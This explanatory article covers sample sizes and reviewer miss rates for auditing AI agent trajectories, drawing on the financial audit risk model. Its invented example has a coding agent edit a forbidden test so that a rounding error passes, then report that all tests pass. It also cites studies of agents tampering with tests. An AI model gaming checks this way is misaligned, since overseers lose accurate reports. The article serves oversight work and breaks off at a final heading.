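# Sampling Risk and Reviewer Misses in Audits of AI Agent Trajectories

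## What an audit of agent trajectories tries to establish

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps. It runs commands, edits files or fills in web forms, looks at the results, and decides what to do next. A trajectory is the full record of one run. It contains the instructions, the model's reasoning where the system shows it, every action and result, and the final output. In an audit, a reviewer, either a person or another AI model, reads some of an agent's trajectories and judges whether each one contains an error. The aim is to find out how often the agent goes wrong.

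Usage varies a little, but Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably. It distinguishes them from the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves the world in. For example, an agent may end by saying that a flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. A run may also end well but contain failed tool calls or invalid actions that its ending doesn't reveal, as *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out, so the reviewer has to read the intermediate steps.

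### A test that no longer tests

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up the code that adds up a shop's invoices, and tells it not to change the tests. (A test is a short piece of code that runs the program on a known case and checks the answer.) The agent's new version is faster, but it rounds at the wrong point, and one test fails because the total comes out as 107.10 instead of 107.11. After a few failed repairs, the agent edits the test file so that any total within 0.05 of the right one passes. Its closing message accurately reports that the code runs three times faster and that all tests pass.

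This trajectory contains a wrong result (invoices a cent off) and a broken instruction (the developer had put the tests off limits). An agent can also take an action nobody authorised, such as uploading the customers' invoices to an outside website to check its arithmetic.

The behaviour in this invented example is common. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists weakening comparisons, altering expected outputs and adding markers that skip a test among the shortcuts coding agents can take. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes changing or deleting tests as a known way for an agent in training to get its reward without solving the task.

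Still, changing a test is sometimes the right thing to do, because the program is now supposed to behave differently and the old test is out of date. People often change tests too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of 6,582 proposed code changes made with a coding agent's involvement and 3,122 made without, in which the human-written ones more often modified and deleted existing tests. A reviewer who flagged every edited test would raise many false alarms, so the reviewer has to work out why the agent made the edit.

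An audit therefore needs a definition of "error" before anyone starts reading. The human reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) searched failed runs for the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing the task, not counting harmless exploration. That definition works for failed runs, but the invoice agent finished its task and passed every check. A definition for runs like that must also cover violations of instructions and permissions.

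### Why reviewers read only a sample

The main obstacle to auditing trajectories is their length. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluation runs of 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task (a token is a word or part of one) and calls manual review at that scale infeasible. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark on which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, already allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and one run lasted 19 days without human intervention.

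These totals overstate how much a reviewer has to read, though. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) logged 1,300 runs of coding agents on large software projects, with a mean of 27.2 million tokens per run. The models wrote only about 0.5% of those tokens. Most of the rest was the same material, which the software fed back to the model at every step. An average run therefore contains roughly 140,000 tokens of the agent's own text, about the length of a novel, plus the output of the commands. A patient reviewer could read one such run, but probably not a thousand. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) argues that as agents do more work faster, the bottleneck moves from producing the work to checking it.

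An AI reviewer can read far more than a person. Desai and colleagues used a language model to help audit all 1,300 runs for cheating, so there was no sampling risk, but they did not measure how much cheating the audit missed. Developers still calibrate AI graders against human graders, who are slow and expensive. Anthropic lists spot checks of a sample among the usual ways to use human graders.

The way an auditor draws the sample determines which runs the audit can describe. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that choose products for a user, drew 200 episodes uniformly at random from its main evaluation. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), AI reviewers read 500 trajectories, 125 from each of four benchmarks, drawn from pools of 365 to 2,318 failed runs. Sampling only failed runs suited a study of how agents fail, but an audit that did the same would miss the invoice agent, because its run counted as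 a success.

### Describing a reviewer in numbers

Suppose that somebody already knows the truth about 1,000 trajectories, and that 50 of them contain an error. A reviewer who doesn't know which ones reads them all, with these (invented) results:

| | Reviewer flags an error | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory contains an error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Trajectory contains no error | 38 | 912 | 950 |
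| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (*s*) is the probability that the reviewer flags an error in the material they read. Here it is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The miss rate (*m*) is 1 − *s*, or 20%. Specificity (*t*) is the probability that the reviewer passes a trajectory that has no error. Here it is 912 out of 950, or 96%. The false-alarm rate is 1 − *t*, or 4%.

A single accuracy figure is misleading when errors are rare. This reviewer judged 952 of the 1,000 trajectories correctly, or 95.2%, but someone who passed every trajectory without opening a file would have scored 95.0%.

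The same thing happens with real counts. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that read trajectories for signs of a faulty benchmark, for instance that the agent had access to the answer. On 298 trajectories that people had also graded, one scanner caught 17 of the 32 cases that the people had marked, missed 15, and raised 18 false alarms. Its accuracy was 89%, which sounds respectable until one works out that a scanner that never flagged anything would have got one more trajectory right. Its sensitivity was 53%. (The human grades served as the truth here, and the paper warns that the graders may have missed violations too.)

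### Where the number 59 comes from

An auditor normally starts without knowing which trajectories are faulty and has to decide how many to read. To do this, the auditor chooses a tolerable error rate *p*, say 5%, which is the share of faulty trajectories that the audit must be able to rule out. The auditor also chooses a confidence, say 95%, which is the probability that the reviewer would find at least one error if the true rate were exactly *p*.

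Assume for now a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and raises no false alarms, and a very large population from which the auditor draws at random. If 5% of trajectories are faulty, one drawn at random is fine with probability 0.95. Two in a row are fine with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For *n* trajectories the chance of a clean audit, one in which the reviewer finds no error, is

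(1 − *p*)^*n*

The auditor wants this to be 5% or less at the tolerable rate. At *n* = 58 it is 5.1%, and at *n* = 59 it is 4.8%. So 59 clean trajectories rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Mohl and colleagues arrive at the same 59 for a grader who misses nothing. Other limits give these sample sizes:

| Tolerable error rate | Clean trajectories needed, 95% confidence | Clean trajectories needed, 99% confidence |
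|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

(The same paper gives 99 for a limit of 2.5%, which looks like a slip. The formula gives 119 for 2.5%, and 99 is the answer for 3%.)

After *n* clean cases, the upper limit on the rate of problems at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who took a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique was safe. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983.

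The size of the population hardly affects how many trajectories the auditor needs to sample. The auditor needs 59 whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. A small population requires slightly fewer. If 10 of 200 trajectories are faulty, a sample of 51 is enough.

A reviewer with the 4% false-alarm rate from the table would flag two or three of 59 trajectories even if the agent had made no errors. Mohl and colleagues assume that somebody checks each flag before it counts, so a false alarm takes time to check but doesn't change the conclusion.

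"95% confidence" means that if 5% or more of the trajectories were faulty, a random sample of 59 would come out clean less than one time in twenty. A clean sample does not show that the agent makes no errors. If 1% of trajectories were faulty, the audit would still come out clean 55% of the time, and a population of 10,000 would contain a hundred faulty ones.

Finding no errors in 59 trajectories also doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the true error rate is below 5%, because that probability depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. An auditor who starts out thinking that the rate is either 1% or 5%, with both equally likely, should give the 5% rate a probability of about 8% after 59 clean trajectories. A colleague who read the same trajectories but began 90% sure of the 5% rate, perhaps because the agent's previous version was that bad, should still give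 it about 44%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, compare the rule of three with calculations of this second sort and favour including prior knowledge explicitly. They note that claiming to know nothing does not settle which prior to use, because different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. They also warn that a deliberately cautious upper limit can mislead later decisions if it is treated as the best guess. For example, an auditor who calculates an upper limit of 5% should not plan as though that were the expected rate.

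### Ruling out a rate and estimating it

The auditor uses the sample of 59 to determine whether they can rule out an error rate of 5% or more, not to estimate the rate. If the auditor finds no errors in the sample, that doesn't mean the agent's error rate is likely to be zero.

Estimating a rate takes more reading than ruling one out. If a perfect reviewer finds 20 faulty trajectories among 200, the estimate is 10%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin is usually approximated as 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* now stands for the rate being estimated. For planning, Mohl and colleagues settle on about 200 trajectories, which keeps the margin under 5 points when the true rate is 10% or lower, though it grows to about 8 points at a rate of 40%. To estimate a rate near 5% to within one point, a perfect reviewer would have to read about 1,800 trajectories,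 thirty times as many as it takes to rule out 5%.

The two aims also differ when an error turns up. If one of the 59 trajectories is faulty, the auditor can no longer rule out an error rate of 5%, because the upper limit rises to about 7.8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one error can read 93 trajectories and accept at most one faulty one, but has to choose that plan before starting. Someone who plans for 59, finds an error and then reads on to 93 has given the agent two chances to pass, so the stated confidence no longer holds.

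Choosing the limit requires a judgement about harm that no formula supplies. Mohl and colleagues call their 5% limit arbitrary. It may be fine when the problem is clumsy code, but it is hard to defend for an agent that can delete customer records. The last row of the table shows what a stricter limit requires.

All of these sample sizes assume that the reviewer recognises every error. They allow for the chance of drawing only good trajectories, which financial auditors call sampling risk, but not for a reviewer who reads the invoice agent's trajectory and misses the loosened comparison, which falls under nonsampling risk. The reviewer in the two-by-two table missed 10 of 50 errors. If that reviewer reads 59 trajectories and reports no errors, the error rate could still be higher than it could be if a reviewer who catches every error reported the same result.

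## The audit risk model and the two ways a review fails

Financial auditors had to deal with incomplete samples and missed errors long before there were AI agents. The profession has a formula for the risk that an error survives the whole process, the audit risk model. In its short form it is

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the probability that a serious error would arise if the company had no safeguards. Control risk is the probability that the company's safeguards, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the probability that the auditor also misses it. The factors multiply because the error has to get past every stage.

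A longer version splits the auditor's own work in two. It appears in an appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of American public companies. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees those audits.)

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR, IR and CR are the audit, inherent and control risks. AP is the risk that analytical procedures miss the error. These are checks on overall figures, for instance comparing the wage bill with the number of staff. TD is the risk that tests of details miss it, which means inspecting individual items such as invoices. An auditor who has decided how much audit risk to accept can solve for TD:

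TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

In the standard's example, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at its maximum, 1. The auditor thinks the controls would stop a serious misstatement about half the time (CR = 0.5) and the analytical procedures would miss 30% of what remains (AP = 0.3). TD is then 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%. An auditor who put no trust in the controls or the analytical procedures would need a TD of 5%.

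With a perfect reviewer and a tolerable error rate of 5%, raising the allowable risk from 5% to 33% reduces the required sample from the 59 items worked out earlier to 22. If the auditor believes that the controls miss 10% and the analytical procedures miss 30%, the product is 3%, already below the target, and under the standard tests of details may not be necessary. Someone with enough faith in an agent's automated checks could use the same arithmetic to justify reading no trajectories.

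Prinsloo (2008), in *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches*, traces the audit risk model to a sampling method by Elliott and Rogers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants included a version in its 1972 statement SAP 54. Its later statement SAS 39 left inherent risk out of the calculation by setting it to 1, and SAS 47 then made it a separate factor.

A sample size close to 59 also appears in the PCAOB's standard, which gives an example in which an auditor finds no deviations in 60 items and accepts that the true rate is probably not above 5%. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, complained that auditors everywhere had turned this example into a rule, which he called "5 & 5 gets ya 60". Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, replied that the example was meant to show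 auditors who chose samples by judgement that 5 or 10 items were far too few. He thought that if it had become a rule, it had probably made samples larger.

### The same factors for an agent

Suppose a company has run a coding agent 1,000 times, and an auditor wants to rule out that 5% or more of the runs the company accepted are faulty. Inherent risk is the probability that the agent would produce that many faulty runs with nothing to stop it. It depends on the task as well as the agent.

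Control risk is the probability that automated checks leave that many faulty runs in place. The checks might include tests that run after every change, a permission system that blocks uploads to outside websites, and a program that looks for suspicious commands. Counts across all the runs, such as how many edited a test file, are fairly close to analytical procedures. Reading individual trajectories corresponds to the tests of details.

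It is easy to confuse control risk with the share of faulty runs that the checks miss. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 runs are faulty and the checks block half of those. The company accepts 950 runs, of which 50, or 5.3%, are faulty, so the error rate is still above the limit. If the checks always perform like this, control risk for an agent this bad is 100%, even though they miss only 50% of the faulty runs. The two figures agree only when the auditor is worried about a single disastrous run, such as one that deletes the customer database. A check that stops half of such runs has a control risk of 50%.

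An agent can also change the control, as the invoice agent did when it loosened the comparison. After that edit, the tests could not catch this error, however good they were when the developer wrote them.

### Reading more, and reading better

The PCAOB standard divides sampling risk, which shrinks as the sample grows, into the risks of two errors. In a test of details, incorrect rejection means the sample points to a serious misstatement where there is none, and incorrect acceptance means the sample looks fine when the accounts are wrong. Incorrect rejection mostly wastes time, because further work would ordinarily correct the error. Incorrect acceptance is more serious because the auditor has no reason to look again. TD in the formula is the risk of incorrect acceptance.

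Nonsampling risk covers everything else, and the standard describes two sources of it that call for different remedies.

One is a procedure that cannot show the error. The standard's example concerns receivables, the money that customers owe a company. An auditor can write to customers on the company's list and ask them to confirm what they owe. Even if the auditor writes to every customer on the list, this will never reveal a debt that is missing from it, because nobody will write to that customer.

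The equivalent for agents is reading isolated steps when the error lies in the relation between steps. A reviewing tool might split each trajectory into single actions and show them to reviewers one at a time. One reviewer sees the invoice agent change a tolerance to 0.05, an ordinary edit in a test file. Another sees the closing message, which accurately reports that all tests pass. To recognise the error, a reviewer has to connect the edit with the developer's instruction not to touch the tests and with the failure just before it, which even a careful reviewer cannot do from single steps.

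The other source is a reviewer who has the evidence but fails to recognise what it means. A reviewer may have the whole trajectory open, with the instruction at the top and the edit on page 40, and still miss the edit's significance. Better instructions, more time or a different reviewer may help with this, but only a different procedure will reveal an error that the current one hides.

A single miss rate combines both kinds of failure. Suppose reviewers see only isolated steps, 30% of an agent's errors lie in relations between steps, and reviewers catch 80% of the rest. Their overall sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. Even if training enabled them to catch every error visible in isolated steps, their sensitivity would rise only to 70%.

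The audit risk model leaves all of this out. A footnote to the appendix states that the nonsampling part of audit risk is "assumed to be negligible" because of the quality controls in effect. An archived version on the PCAOB website dates this wording to a 1983 amendment. The main text of the standard also says that firms can make nonsampling risk negligible through adequate planning, supervision and proper conduct.

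The PCAOB has amended the paragraph on nonsampling risk, effective 15 December 2026, but the change is editorial. It removes a cross-reference to a standard that the board is withdrawing and shortens "a firm's audit practice" to "a firm's audit". The amended paragraph keeps both sources of nonsampling risk and the claim that good management can make this risk negligible.

That claim looks optimistic even for accountants. In the release that adopted the change, the PCAOB (2024) reported that in about 40% of the public-company audits its inspectors reviewed in 2022, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for the opinion in at least one respect. That was up 11 percentage points from 2020. The figure isn't a miss rate, because an auditor can do too little work without missing a misstatement. But it shows that even a profession with licences, supervisors and inspectors can't assume its reviews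 are adequate. Reviewers of agent trajectories usually have fewer of these safeguards, and the scanner in the study by Mohl and colleagues missed 15 of 32 marked cases, which is far from negligible.

### How the two risks combine

Take a batch that contains exactly one faulty trajectory. Let SR be the probability that the auditor's sample leaves it out, and *m* the reviewer's miss rate. The audit fails if the faulty trajectory is not in the sample, or if it is in the sample and the reviewer misses it:

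detection risk = SR + (1 − SR) × *m*

If the auditor reads half the batch and the reviewer misses 20% of the errors in that half, detection risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%.

The review finds the faulty trajectory only if the auditor draws it (50%) and the reviewer recognises it (80%), so the chance of finding it is 40%. The audit risk model multiplies its factors because an error survives only if every stage fails. Here one failure is enough, so multiplying SR by *m* to get 10% understates the risk of missing the trajectory. That product would be right if the reviewer got a chance to catch trajectories that the sample had left out.

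Detection risk therefore cannot fall below the reviewer's miss rate. If the auditor who could accept a TD of 33% is worried about one disastrous run, a perfect reviewer would have to read two thirds of the batch, and a reviewer with 80% sensitivity would have to read 83%. A reviewer with 50% sensitivity could not reach that level of risk, because even reading every trajectory would leave a 50% risk of missing that run.

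When several trajectories are faulty, the reviewer has to miss every one that the sample contains. If *k* of them are in the sample, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of missing them all is *m*^*k*. Since *k* depends on the draw, the auditor has to add up the possibilities:

detection risk = Σ P(*k* in sample) × *m*^*k*

The sum runs from *k* = 0 to the number of faulty trajectories, *D*. For a random sample of *n* of the *N* trajectories, the probability of drawing exactly *k* faulty ones is C(*D*, *k*) × C(*N* − *D*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

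For example, suppose that 2 of 200 trajectories are faulty, that the auditor reads 100, and that the reviewer misses half of all errors. The sample contains neither faulty trajectory with probability 0.249, exactly one with probability 0.503, and both with probability 0.249. The detection risk is

0.249 × 1 + 0.503 × 0.5 + 0.249 × 0.25 = 0.56

So there is a 56% chance that the audit finds nothing. The same calculation for other cases gives:

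| Trajectories read, out of 200 | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer misses 20% | Reviewer misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 64% | 77% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% | 56% |
| 150 | 6% | 16% | 39% |
| 200 | 0% | 4% | 25% |

The last row has no sampling risk because the reviewer reads everything. A perfect reviewer is certain to find an error, but the reviewer with a 50% miss rate has a one in four chance of missing both. To reduce the risk after a full reading to 5%, *m*² must be at most 0.05, which requires a miss rate of at most 22%, or a sensitivity of at least 78%. The scanner from Mohl and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 53%, would leave a risk of about 22%.

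An audit that uses an AI reviewer to read everything, as Desai and colleagues did with their 1,300 runs, belongs in this last row. This removes the sampling risk, but the auditor then depends entirely on the reviewer's miss rate, which somebody has to measure.

This matters more when there are fewer faulty trajectories to find. If there is only one, a reviewer who reads every trajectory needs a sensitivity of 95% to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%. If there are ten, a sensitivity of 26% is enough to reduce the risk of missing them all to the same level, and a reviewer who misses half of all faulty trajectories would miss all ten only about once in a thousand audits. A mediocre reviewer with time to read everything will probably notice that an agent often goes wrong, but may well miss a single run in which it did something terrible.

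Those low figures for ten errors assume that the misses are independent. If the agent loosened a test in all ten runs and the reviewer doesn't recognise this as a problem, they may well pass all ten. In the extreme case, the reviewer either recognises this type of error every time or never does, with a 50% chance of each. The risk after a full reading is then 50%, whether there are two faulty trajectories or ten.

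### When the checks and the reviewer miss the same errors

The PCAOB appendix multiplies risks that it describes as independent, and accountants have criticised this for decades. With agents, reviewers may also tend to miss the errors that are subtle enough to pass the automated checks.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that half of an agent's errors are obvious and half are subtle. The rates are invented:

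| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks let the error through | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Reviewer would miss the error | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Checks and reviewer both fail | 1% | 63% | 32% |

The checks miss 50% of errors and the reviewer misses 64% of those, so 32% of errors get past both. The reviewer's overall miss rate is only 40%, but the checks have removed most of the easy errors, so the ones left are harder to catch on average. Multiplying the overall rates, 50% and 40%, would give 20%, which is too low.

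The multiplication is valid as long as each factor describes the errors that earlier stages have let through. The standard defines AP and TD this way, as the risk of missing a misstatement that has already escaped the controls. An auditor of agents therefore needs the reviewer's miss rate on errors that have passed the automated checks, rather than on ordinary errors, because those are the only errors the reviewer sees.

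Dependence between the checks and the reviewer can also lower the share of errors that escape both. A test suite is good at detecting a total that is a cent off, which a tired reader may well overlook. A reader can notice that the agent sent customer data to an outside website, which the tests may not cover. Suppose that arithmetic and permission errors are equally common, that the checks let through 10% of arithmetic errors and 90% of permission errors, and that the reviewer misses 70% of arithmetic errors and 10% of permission errors. The overall rates are still 50% for the checks and 40% for the reviewer, which multiply to 20%, but only 8% of errors escape both. The product can therefore overstate the risk when a developer chooses checks for the errors that people find hard to see.

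Accounting research has mostly studied whether auditors allow for dependence between the risks when they assess them. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), by Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, describes two hypothetical firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. The controls are more likely to let a serious misstatement through in the riskier firm, so the auditor should assign it a higher control risk. In the researchers' cases, auditors adjusted later assessments based on earlier ones.

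Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases and found a positive correlation between their judgements of inherent and control risk. They take this as a sign that auditors recognise the dependence between the two risks. It might also mean that an auditor with a bad impression of a client rates both risks as high. Either way, the correlation doesn't show whether the adjustments were the right size.

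Kinney doubted that auditors should judge the factors separately. He imagined asking an airport security worker how many passengers would carry guns if there were no controls, and how many of those guns the controls would catch. The worker has never seen the airport without controls, and passengers behave as they do partly because they expect controls. Kinney preferred to ask directly how likely a plane is to leave with a gun on board.

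An agent's behaviour can depend on its checks in the same way. The invoice agent loosened the tests because they were failing, which it couldn't have done if there had been no tests. Unlike an airport, a developer can switch off the checks and run the agent in a sealed test environment, but the agent may then behave differently. Kinney's approach avoids this problem because the auditor samples runs that passed the checks and estimates how likely it is that too many faulty ones remain among them.

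Leslie proposed a different fix, which grouped inherent risk with the controls that prevent errors and kept only the controls that detect errors as a separate factor. He pointed out that a financial institution full of share certificates needs a vault and guards, but a maker of two-ton concrete supports would gain almost nothing from a fence, so an auditor should give the fence hardly any credit. For an agent, a block on outside uploads would belong with the agent's tendency to err, and a test suite that runs afterwards would remain a separate factor.

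Both men worried about counting the same evidence twice. A developer who sees few faulty runs among those that passed the checks might conclude both that the agent rarely makes mistakes and that the checks are strict, and then multiply two low risk estimates that rest on the same observation.

### The risk that remains after a clean audit

As with the 59 clean trajectories, the chance that there are too many errors despite a clean audit depends on what the auditor believed beforehand. Even with a detection risk of 5%, this chance can be much higher than 5%.

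Suppose 900 of 1,000 batches of trajectories have an error rate at the tolerable limit, and the other 100 contain no errors. With a detection risk of 5%, 45 of the 900 bad batches produce a clean audit. All 100 good batches do too, assuming somebody has checked and dismissed any false alarms. So 45 of the 145 clean audits, or 31%, are misleading. If only 500 of the 1,000 batches were bad, 25 of 525 clean audits would be misleading, or about 5%.

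The audit risk model gives the joint probability that a batch is bad and the audit misses it. With 900 bad batches this is 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5%, which is comfortably inside a 5% target. An auditor holding a clean report needs the posterior probability, the chance that the batch is bad given that the audit found nothing. If π is the probability of a bad batch before the audit and *D* now stands for the detection risk, the posterior probability is

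π*D* / (π*D* + 1 − π)

Leslie argued that an auditor's opinion should rest on this calculation. In his main example, control risk, analytical risk and the risk of the detailed tests multiply to 3%. If the auditor initially sees a 50% chance of a serious error, the posterior risk is 2.9%. If the auditor initially sees a 90% chance, the posterior risk is 21%, but the American formula with inherent risk included gives 2.7%. If the auditor already knows that the accounts are wrong, the formula gives a joint risk of 3%, even though the chance of an error is 100%.

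This disagreement was between countries. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) contrasts the planning model used in the United States and Britain, which multiplies the component risks, with the posterior model used in Canada.

Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, also preferred the posterior probability and pointed out that calculating it requires both of the test's error rates, including how often the test rejects correct accounts. Kinney had made a similar correction to Leslie's figures. In a case with a 25% prior, he assumed false alarm rates of 5% for the analytical procedures and 10% for the detailed tests, which raised the posterior risk from 0.99% to 1.16%. For trajectories, the correction is unnecessary if somebody checks each flag before it counts. Without that check, fewer good batches get clean audits, so bad batches make up a larger share of those that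 do.

The 31% also depends on the alternative being a batch with no errors, which few agents produce. In the earlier example, where the alternative to a 5% error rate was 1%, the same 90% prior fell only to 44%. A clean audit is weaker evidence when the two rates are closer together. In one of Leslie's examples, the auditor puts half the probability just below the limit and half just above it, and the posterior risk stays at almost exactly 50%.

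Leslie thought that auditors should therefore spread their prior over many possible error rates. Kinney doubted that this would change sample sizes much and thought the roughness of the auditor's guesses might matter more. But Leslie's figures show that it can change the risk a good deal. With a 75% prior probability of serious error, the two-point calculation gives a posterior risk of 8.3%. When Leslie spread the same 75% over rates at and above the limit, and the remaining 25% over rates below it, the posterior risk was 24.6%.

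Defenders of the joint formula reply that it is a planning aid. The PCAOB appendix says the model is not meant as a complete mathematical formula, and says only that some auditors find it useful when planning. Prinsloo's review of the criticisms concludes that auditors should use it only for planning. Kinney added that the formula shows which factors matter and in which direction. He also said he had never heard anyone reject it because they wanted larger samples.

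Leslie argued that auditors should plan for the conclusion they will have to reach at the end. With a 75% prior and a target of 3%, his posterior model required a sample 1.77 times as large as SAS 39 did, and Kinney's allowance for false alarms raised this to 1.88. An auditor who planned with the simpler SAS 39 formula and found nothing would wrongly believe that the target had been met. Leslie's approach seems right for any audit whose result somebody will quote as evidence that an agent is safe. The SAS 39 formula is still reasonable for deciding whether to spend the next week on better automated checks or on more reading.

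Kinney's more practical reply was that an auditor who expects errors would probably estimate how many there were so that the client could correct them, rather than try to rule them out. Leslie suggested that such an auditor could start with a small sample and enlarge it if the expected error didn't appear, whereas auditors usually enlarge the sample when an error does appear.

An auditor may have every agent trajectory reviewed and still be unsure whether any are faulty. Suppose the auditor starts out 90% sure that 2 of 200 trajectories are faulty, and otherwise expects none to be. A reviewer who misses half of all errors reads all 200 and finds nothing. The probability that the two faulty trajectories are there falls only to 69%. The auditor cannot enlarge the sample, so they have to find out more about the reviewer or have someone read the trajectories again.

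## How reviewer misses enlarge the sample

When the population is large, a reviewer's misses change the arithmetic behind the number 59 in only one place. A trajectory counts against the agent if it is faulty, which has probability *p*, and if the reviewer notices, which has probability *s*. Assume again that somebody checks every flag, so that false alarms drop out. A trajectory drawn at random then yields a confirmed error with probability *p* × *s*, and the chance that *n* of them yield none is

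(1 − *ps*)^*n*

Let *b* be the detection risk that the auditor is willing to accept. The auditor needs at least

*n* = ln(*b*) / ln(1 − *ps*)

trajectories, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the reviewer with 80% sensitivity and a limit of 5%, *ps* is 0.04. With *b* at 5%, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.0408, or 73.4, so the auditor has to read 74 trajectories instead of 59. Other cases, all with *b* at 5%, come out as follows:

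| Tolerable error rate | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 | 149 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 | 299 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 299 | 748 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 | 1,497 |

The number 59 appears twice because only the product *ps* matters. A perfect reviewer at a 5% limit and a reviewer at a 10% limit who misses half of all errors both have a 5% chance of finding an error in each trajectory.

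When *ps* is small, ln(1 − *ps*) is close to −*ps*, and the sample is roughly 3/(*ps*). The auditor can therefore estimate the sample by dividing the perfect reviewer's sample by *s*. Dividing 59 by 0.5 gives 118, and dividing it by 0.2 gives 295, both slightly too low. A fairly good reviewer adds few trajectories to the sample. At the 5% limit, a drop in *s* from 100% to 80% adds 15 trajectories, while a drop from 50% to 20% adds 180.

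### Easy errors, hard errors and invisible ones

Some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of deleted tests but only 10% of loosened comparisons, and the agent makes these two errors equally often. If 5% of trajectories are faulty, the chance that a random one contains an error that the reviewer catches is 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 2.5%. A reviewer who caught half of each kind would have the same chance, so both need 119 trajectories for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Only the average catch rate affects this calculation, because every trajectory is drawn from the same mixture of errors.

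That average has to reflect the errors that this agent makes, in the proportions in which it makes them. If nine tenths of its errors are loosened comparisons, the same reviewer's average sensitivity is 18%, and the sample rises from 119 to 332. (The average is also not enough when the auditor doesn't know which mixture applies. The risk is then an average over the possible mixtures, and the bad ones dominate it.)

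Errors that the reviewer cannot catch add nothing to the product of error rate and sensitivity. If a reviewing tool shows steps only in isolation, and an agent's only errors lie in the relation between steps, sensitivity is zero and every audit comes out clean, however large the sample.

A reviewer's average sensitivity can hide a kind of error that the reviewer never catches. If a reviewer always catches one kind of error and never catches another, the average is 50% when the two are equally common. An auditor using that average might find no errors in 119 trajectories and conclude that fewer than 5% are faulty, but this conclusion depends on the two kinds being equally common. If 30% of the trajectories contained the kind the reviewer misses and none contained the other, the audit would still have found no errors.

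### Mohl and colleagues' plan, and its assumptions

Mohl and colleagues used this formula to plan their review of benchmark transcripts. They assumed that human graders catch 80% of violations and AI scanners 50%. For a limit of 5%, that requires about 75 transcripts if people read them and about 120 if a scanner does. (Their figure of 199 for a scanner at a limit of 2.5% contains the same slip as their figure for a perfect grader. The formula gives 239.)

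They tested two models as scanners on four kinds of violation in held-out benchmarks, and five of the eight combinations had an estimated sensitivity below the 50% they describe as conservative. At the lowest estimate, 17%, an audit would need 351 transcripts, though these estimates rest on few confirmed violations and are very uncertain.

The plan also assumes that the transcripts are independent draws from the same distribution. Mohl and colleagues expect violations of this assumption to matter little in most cases. That may be too optimistic for agents, because developers often run an agent several times on the same task, and a confusing task can make it fail every time. Suppose that 5% of tasks produce a faulty run on every attempt, and an auditor picks 12 tasks at random and reads five runs of each. A perfect reviewer of these 60 trajectories finds an error only if at least one of the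 bad tasks is among the 12, so the audit finds no errors 54% of the time.

Veterinary researchers have the same trouble with cows, which share pens, herds and farms. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a common remedy, which is to multiply the sample by a design effect:

1 + (*c* − 1) × ρ

Here *c* is the number of animals from each group, or runs of each task. The intracluster correlation ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, with 0 meaning no more alike than members of different groups and 1 meaning identical. In the example, *c* is 5 and ρ is 1, so the auditor needs 5 × 59, or 295 trajectories. A perfect reviewer could read just one run from each of the 59 tasks, but an imperfect reviewer benefits somewhat from the repeated runs because they give several chances to notice the same fault.

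### What veterinarians worked out

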